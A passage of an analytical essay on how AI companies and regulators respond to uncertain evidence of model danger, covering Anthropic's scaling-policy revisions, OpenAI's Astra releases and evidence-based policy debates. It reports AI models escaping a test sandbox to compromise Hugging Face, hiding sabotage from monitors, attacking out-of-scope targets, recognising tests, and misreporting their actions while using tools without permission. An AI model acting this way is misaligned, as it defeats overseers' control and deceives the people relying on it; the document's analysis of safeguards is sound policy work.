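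Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a search for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a new jailbreak. Scientists with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For instance, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

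The restriction imposed only a small burden, since most users would never ask about biological weapons and Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computing. Under the expected-loss rule, a burden that small is worth accepting even when the probability of danger is low, so the rule-out standard led to a reasonable decision. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't change this much, because it could not exclude a doubling of novices' chances.

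Critics accused Anthropic of changing its commitments before launching Opus 4. The company's changelog records two changes they could cite. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Without that change, it would have had to define the Level 4 tests before Opus 4. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels. The same update added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

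The other change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Level 3 security had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

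That argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward. A company that lowers a standard just before having to meet it may have learned something about the threat, or may have been unable to comply. Outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic's launch announcement listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as work still to do, which fits either explanation.

Anthropic meant the Level 3 protections to be provisional. It said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. By July 2026, its policy was to "maintain or improve" them, so they had become permanent without a finding that the threshold had been crossed. This does little harm when the safeguard is so light, but a more burdensome restriction could persist in the same way.

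A safeguard may also fail to work after a company switches it on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a computer security blogger's reading of that disclosure, the company retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

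### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called this a precautionary approach. The safeguards included training the model to refuse requests with possible weapons uses, automated monitoring of all conversations and action against accounts that broke the rules.

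Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards without confirming that their models had a dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy required this once the company could not rule out the capability. OpenAI's framework allowed it but didn't clearly require it, because its threshold applies to models that reach the dangerous level. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent with ordinary safeguards on the same evidence, a critic would have struggled to show that the company had broken a rule.

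In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a more serious danger when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. These two decisions suggest a habit of precaution, but outsiders have more reason to rely on a written rule, since a company under commercial pressure can drop a habit without telling anyone.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed triggers

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and largely abandoned the rule-out standard for future dangers. Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

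Its main example was biology, which it described as a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models passed most of the quick tests, which left the company without a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. A large laboratory trial the company had supported did not settle the question.

The same thing was happening with AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could automate much of that work, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for all its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. That was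 a practical solution, because writing an unnecessary report does little harm compared with misjudging the threshold.

Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the change, because a rule-out standard is designed for ambiguous cases, and Anthropic had followed it in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. The company gave two further reasons. First, it had hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to convince governments and rival companies to act, but its doubts made them hard to persuade. A company that says only that it can't rule out a danger has a weak case for new laws. Second, it described the political climate as hostile to regulation.

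The other reason was how hard the safeguards at higher levels would be to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND study that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic could not rule out a capability that required such security, it would have to stop developing or deploying the model. The company considered defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

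The expected-loss rule helps explain why a standard that worked for Opus 4 could become hard to keep. A long pause in development costs far more than classifiers. It may also prevent less harm if rivals carry on, which is the argument Anthropic stressed most. Both differences raise the cut-off probability, so "we can't rule it out" is no longer enough to justify a pause. But a company also counts its own lost revenue, so if it decides for itself when a safeguard has become too expensive, it will tend to decide too early.

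### What replaced them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Those recommendations still put the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" at each level of danger that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic no longer specifies which tests or safeguards the argument must include, because it considers fixed lists too rigid for capabilities that nobody has seen yet.

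For its own models, the company makes firmer promises about some dangers than others. It will keep the Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so it no longer has to determine whether each new model has crossed that threshold. For more advanced capabilities, it mostly promises to pursue safety goals, publish its progress and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

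An early Risk Report showed a weakness of the new approach. In it, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Under the old rule, failing to make the case would have triggered stronger safeguards. The new policy lets an outside reviewer publish an objection, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether the argument is good enough, and the objection does not trigger any particular safeguard.

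### The dispute over pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the company couldn't build the safeguards, it would have to pause. Version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

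- Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

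The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause. The wording supports this criticism. Doubt about a model's capabilities was a reason for caution under the old policy, whereas doubt about competitors removes the duty to delay under the new one. Such doubt will be common because companies keep their most advanced work secret. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not know whether either situation applies.

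OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's duty therefore stays in place when it is unsure what its rivals are doing, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not take effect under the same uncertainty.

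Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in an essay published the same day. He argued that the old policy had never been an unconditional promise to pause, because Anthropic could always revise it and had said it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving people a different impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. His argument is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it doesn't show that the new policy protects the public as well as the old one did.

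GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the policy a mixed review. GovAI thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. It likes that the new reports make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the reports.

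GovAI is right that an empty promise protects nobody, and a false one may be worse, because governments might rely on it. But the old promise had force at some levels. Anthropic says the need to comply with the Level 3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers. The company may feel less pressure from a public goal that it grades itself on. GovAI's worry that other companies may imitate Anthropic is also realistic, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

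After version 3.0 appeared, readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. The company clarified in April 2026 that it could, and it added in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it. This gives the public some idea of the company's intentions, but it doesn't restore the duty to pause.

### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

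Anthropic has since defined its threshold for automated AI research more exactly, but the definition was still ambiguous. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in what AI systems can do or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In July it revised the definition again to exclude AI that merely kept progress from slowing down. The company admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

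A numerical estimate didn't settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Because the estimate was so close to two, small choices about how to measure progress could change the conclusion.

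On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy now covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

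This works like an early-warning rule, which is useful because test scores show the pace of progress only after the research is finished. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it didn't recognise an acceleration until after it had happened. A company that waits for the scores may therefore act too late, but acting on a forecast risks a false alarm.

The response to the warning is less clear. Anthropic plans to keep thorough records of its AI development, search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and invest in stronger security, but these were already goals in its policy. It has to delay a model only if it has the required evidence about its competitors. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

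Outsiders also can't check the forecast. METR saw private data but could not publish some of it, including Anthropic's predictions for future models, because the company wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

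## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

A company that can't show its model is safe has several options besides releasing it to everyone or keeping it from everyone. They differ in how fast they take effect, what drawbacks they have, which dangers they reduce and how easily the company can reverse them.

### Six responses between full release and none

| Response | Speed | Main cost | What it can prevent | Can the company undo it? |
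|---|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Days, if a system already exists | Computing power, privacy and some interrupted work | Long campaigns of misuse | Yes, at once |
| Stricter refusals | Days for a filter, weeks for retraining | Refusals of legitimate requests | Misuse by people who can't get past the refusals | Yes, though retraining takes time |
| Vetted access | Weeks to set up | Other users lose the capability | Misuse by strangers, but not through stolen accounts | Yes, by admitting more people |
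| Staged release | Adds weeks or months | Later users have to wait | Widespread harm from problems that early use reveals | Yes, unless the weights are public |
| Internal use only | Immediate | All customers lose the model | Misuse by customers, but not theft or harm by the model itself | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Pause in development | Immediate | Delayed research and products | Accidents in training and more dangerous successors | Yes, but the lost time is gone |

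These speeds are rough, because a company can extend an existing system much faster than it can build a new one. Companies usually combine several responses.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system. Detectors watch a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they should stop the activity. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. A quick attack could be over within that hour, so monitoring is more useful against long campaigns.

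Stricter refusals block less useful work if a company applies them to fewer people. OpenAI trained its Astra model to switch to stricter refusals for accounts that it considers higher risk, so that other users can still get help with most work that has both good and bad uses.

Keeping a model inside the company does not fully protect the public. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No malicious customer was involved.

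A company choosing among several responses should compare the costs and benefits of each with those of the next less restrictive one. In the original worked example, vetted access cost $100 million and prevented 90% of a possible $2 billion of harm. Suppose withholding the model from everyone would cost $600 million and prevent 99%. Withholding would be better than an ordinary release if the probability of danger were above 30%. But it would cost $500 million more than vetted access and prevent at most $180 million more harm, so the company should never choose it.

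The choice between vetting and withholding depends on how well vetting works. If vetting stopped only half the harm, withholding would prevent up to $980 million more harm than vetting and would be the better choice at probabilities above 51%.

### Why publishing weights needs stronger evidence

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this once people have their own copies of the weights. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive.

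Sharing the weights with a small group is only slightly safer. Authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but Barnett points out that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Even a developer that deleted an unreleased model could not easily prove it, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

The worked example can show how much more evidence a company needs before it publishes weights. It assumed that the company kept to its first choice for a year, which is realistic for published weights. Suppose instead that the company keeps the model on its servers, would notice within a month if an ordinary release was dangerous, and would then switch to vetted access. A dangerous model would cause $167 million of harm in the first month. Over the other eleven months, vetted access would cost $92 million and let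 through $183 million of harm. The total loss would be $442 million, compared with $2 billion if the weights were public.

Under these assumptions, the company should restrict the model from the start only if the probability of danger is above 41%. For published weights, the cut-off is still 5.6%. At the original estimate of 10%, the company could offer the model through its servers and watch it closely, but it should not publish the weights unless further tests lowered the probability below 5.6%.

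The advantage depends on noticing the danger quickly. If noticing it took six months instead of one, the cut-off for the hosted model would fall to about 11%. If the harm stayed hidden all year, the advantage would disappear.

Tests also have to be more demanding if a developer wants to publish a model's weights. People who have the weights can remove the model's refusals, train it further for a dangerous task, and keep trying for years with better tools. The developer therefore needs evidence about what the model could do after such changes. If it hosts the model instead, it can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond to the results.

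### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release of weights with GPT-2, a text-writing model announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It first published a version less than a tenth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI used the time to study the risks with outside researchers. They found that people often considered GPT-2's text credible, and that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so withholding the original no longer did much to prevent misuse.

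No serious harm from GPT-2 has come to light since its release, which suggests that the alarm about this model was false. Concern about the technology was better founded, since by 2024 OpenAI was reporting that it had closed accounts that used its much stronger models in covert propaganda campaigns.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages still looks reasonable given what it knew. The decision delayed researchers by nine months, and nobody then had much experience of how people would misuse such a model. But the staging had two weaknesses. OpenAI couldn't recall weights it had released, and an absence of misuse with a small, clumsy model was poor evidence about a larger one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead give a few users access to the full model first, which tests the model it plans to release.

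### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to the public. It instead gave access to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became common.

Anthropic's main evidence was its report that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could describe only a few without helping attackers. Outsiders could check those few but had to trust Anthropic about the total.

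The UK AI Security Institute provided better independent evidence. In its tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

Sceptics questioned whether the model was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. AISLE, a security company, gave small, freely available models the pieces of code containing some of the most impressive flaws Anthropic's model had found, and the small models found many of them too. This is useful evidence that parts of the skill were already widespread. But AISLE had told the models where to look, and much of the work is finding the right few lines among millions.

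OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic therefore probably gave defenders only a short head start. It was still useful to companies that used it to repair flaws, but smaller software makers outside the programme got no direct help.

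In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a company executive calling that release "deliberately more conservative". Access thus widened within about two months, as stronger safeguards partly replaced limits on who could use the model. However, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had banned Mythos and affirmed the ban on 3 September.

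### Astra on 7 August

OpenAI's decision about Astra began with weaker evidence. When the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, it had only a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments to go on. OpenAI says a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
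- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the weights. The company also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools, and told the White House it planned to delay the release.

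These measures suited the evidence. The results were preliminary, but the steps were quick and reversible. No customer had Astra yet, so nobody lost a tool they relied on. The burden fell on OpenAI's researchers at first, and later on customers who had to wait for the model. The early start also gave OpenAI almost four weeks to build safeguards before the launch. If it had waited for confirmation on 1 September, it would have had to delay the release or launch with weaker protection.

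On 7 August, outsiders could verify only that OpenAI had publicly committed to being careful. The company had named the threshold and listed its precautions but published no test scores.

### Two separate reasons for pausing

OpenAI was also pausing work that summer because of the Hugging Face incident. Astra played no part in the incident, but some of the pauses affected its training, so it is easy to confuse the two. The paused work included reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

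| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which a leading model could execute code or reach the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
| Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | After two weeks |
| Hugging Face incident | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | 28 August |
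| Possible Critical capability | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | As each activity met the rules |

OpenAI itself didn't always separate the incident from the Astra results. On 18 August it cited both as reasons for slowing down and reported that a significant number of Astra activities were still on hold. On 1 September it linked the two-week pause to the incident.

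OpenAI responded to the preliminary test scores with a limited measure that let any activity continue if it was secure enough. The longer pauses in training its most advanced models were not a response to the scores, but followed a real break-in, which is much stronger evidence of danger.

### The evidence for the Critical label

OpenAI had good reason to distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of tasks based on known flaws. In one task, the model failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. The score therefore reflected Astra's recall of published flaws as well as its ability to develop attacks.

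The fresh benchmark of newer flaws gave stronger evidence. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorised.

The trials on real software were even more convincing. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Up to 64 copies of the model could help with the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then realised this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

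Results from an outside test were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran in cooperation with OpenAI on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The company still judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

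Irregular's failures don't refute OpenAI's successes, and the targets, time limits and tools may have differed. But the first condition for the Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems, and the trials that OpenAI described in most detail involved one browser and one operating system. Whether the evidence meets that condition depends on how one reads it. With evidence this close to the threshold, applying the stronger safeguards was sensible, since OpenAI could loosen them later if the label proved too cautious.

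### The release and what it cost defenders

OpenAI assigned the Critical label on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, starting with businesses. It limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. Other defenders could later apply to Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

OpenAI measured how much the limits affected legitimate security work. In one test, the model had to show that a flaw could be exploited, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

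These are large losses for a defender outside the programme, but GPT-5.6 Sol had completed only 5% and 8% of the same tasks with ordinary safeguards. Most users therefore lost little that they already had, though they missed the improvement while attackers were also getting better tools.

A monitor that looked for unauthorised actions by the model could interrupt other customers' long tasks, even if those tasks had nothing to do with security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

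This matched the evidence much better than either extreme. A general release with every function would have given criminals the same help as defenders, and withholding the whole model would have denied it to people who wanted it for writing or ordinary programming. The main flaw was that the vetted programme opened fully only after the launch, so many defenders had to wait for the functions they most needed. Starting the vetting earlier would have shortened that wait without helping attackers.

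### What outsiders could check about Astra's safeguards

By 3 September, outsiders knew far more than they had in August, because the system card described the tests and gave many of the results. OpenAI withheld the technical details and the names of the products Astra had attacked, since the flaws might not have been fixed. Once the products' makers fix the flaws and publish the details, other researchers will be able to check some of the system card's claims.

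The evidence for the safeguards was harder to assess. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version could help attackers. Four outside companies looked for ways around the protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI, which could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new ways to get forbidden help in its own search and then added defences. The outside companies' result is therefore weak evidence that no serious gaps remained.

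Outside evaluators also had little time to study how Astra would behave on its own; Apollo Research had three days. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

The results from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also differed. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident, with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests OpenAI ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The institute simulated a model discovering that it could reach the internet while working on a hard security exercise. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of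 500.

One explanation is that Astra had learned to avoid the particular mistake behind the incident without becoming equally careful elsewhere. It may also have detected that it was in the institute's simulation. The institute could not tell how much this affected the results and was still investigating.

These doubts matter because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When instructed to, Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from the company's monitors. OpenAI released the model because it judged Astra better behaved overall, and it relied on monitoring as a second line of defence. That judgment is defensible, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the public evidence that Astra was a very capable hacker.

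The US government had also reviewed the model on a voluntary basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but outsiders can't tell from that description what the reviewers found.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

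OpenAI withheld the model because of its conduct. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Vetted access would not have solved this problem. Vetting reduces the danger from customers who would misuse a capable model, but a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions can harm an honest customer just as easily. Monitoring might have caught some of the incidents, but the model is much less useful to a customer who has to check everything it reports.

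Withholding the model also deprived customers of only an improvement, since they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. That was a much smaller loss than withholding the first Astra would have caused, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence of severe harm to justify the decision.

Outsiders had even less information than they had about the first Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Several academics welcomed the decision to hold it back in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. One of them, Andrea Baronchelli, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

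Jain's comparison with the previous model shows that behaviour got worse, but it doesn't settle that question, because a model can be slightly better than a bad predecessor and still not be safe enough. GPT-6 Astra benefited from this kind of comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in the test based on the Hugging Face incident.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford similarly called for independent oversight of such choices. Their concern is reasonable even if OpenAI chose correctly. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI withheld it and explained why. If another company found the same faults and released its model anyway, the public might never hear about the test results.

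## What regulators can require before the evidence is settled

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff thought the model wasn't good enough. A government would need a law that allowed it to block the release and enough evidence to satisfy that law. The amount of evidence depends on the action. A government needs very little to ask a company questions and much more to take a model off the market.

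### How a regulator's position differs from a developer's

A regulator usually knows less than the developer, which has the model, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests. European authorities depended on company disclosures to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

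A regulator also has to give reasons that it can defend in court, whereas a company can restrict its own product on mere suspicion. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to speed their growth, because it might make bacteria resistant to related human medicines. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, and in 2002 an EU court upheld the ban even though scientists still disagreed about the risk. The judges ruled that authorities can act before they have full proof, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk.

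If one company is too cautious, its customers can go elsewhere, but a mistaken law affects every developer and may take years to repeal. The advantage of a law is that it also binds a company's rivals. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause largely because rivals would carry on, and a law that covered them too would remove that problem, at least within one country's reach.

A regulator should also count harm to the whole public, much of which a company can ignore. So a regulator may have good reason to act on weaker evidence than a company would, even though it has less evidence and must justify its decisions more fully.

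### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause such harm.

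The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements.

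There are good reasons for this position. Rules written before anyone understands a danger may fail to address it, as may be happening now with rules based on training compute. They may also impose a lasting burden to prevent harm that was never likely.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can delay action on real risks, because some dangers leave much less evidence than others:

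- Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, so researchers study the easier ones.
- An unprecedented disaster leaves no record before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.
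- AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who would have to find the evidence.

They also compare the debate with earlier ones about tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which industries tried to postpone regulation by calling for more research. They print a 1965 statement about tobacco next to a passage from the Lofgren letter and ask the reader to tell them apart.

This history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show that this one is wrong, because an honest sceptic may use the same words as a tobacco company. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen researchers did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't refute the argument.

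The Challenger example is a better argument for reporting near misses than for acting without evidence. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but managers discounted this evidence of danger.

Casper and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself. A company with no duty to look for dangers may prefer not to look. They quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down product risks, since an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court. If a government won't require disclosure until it has proof of harm, and only disclosure would provide that proof, it could wait indefinitely.

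### Rules that restrict and rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone *substantive* regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt *process* regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

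"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process measures that would produce evidence. For instance, governments could require developers to register advanced models, assess their risks, allow independent assessments, report incidents and document their security. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

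Many people who want strong evidence before restrictions agree with much of this. Later in 2025, most of the seventeen researchers joined others in proposing that governments encourage testing before release and require large companies to publish more about their safety practices. They also wanted testers to disclose their working conditions, including who paid them and how much access they had. In their view, governments should also track harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Those researchers need protection because companies' terms of service often forbid the methods these tests need.

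The same group suggested agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response. People who disagree about when a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about restrictions.

One objection to the list from Casper and colleagues is that its duties would burden developers. They reply that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on it. This is a good answer for those companies, but less so for a small firm with no safety staff. Turning the promises into legal duties would still matter, because a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did.

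The other objection is that reports would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. They are right, although a government could also rush to pass a bad law after an alarming report. Publishing the report with an expert's assessment would reduce that danger more than keeping the report secret would.

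Casado's condition also favours these duties. Measuring the marginal risk requires studies like the 2025 laboratory trial, in which volunteers used models without their usual biology filters. Researchers can run such a study on a closed model only if its developer cooperates.

The expected-loss calculation helps explain why rules that produce evidence need less proof than restrictions do. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the model in the original worked example is dangerous. The expected loss is $40 million for an ordinary release and $104 million for restricting the model, so restricting it would be a mistake. But if the regulator requires the test with 80% sensitivity and restricts the model only after a positive result, the expected loss falls to about $23 million. The test is worth requiring if it costs less than $17 million, including the cost of any delay.

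Regulators should still require evidence only when a danger is plausible. If its probability is below the earlier testing limit of 0.7%, even a free test would not change the decision.

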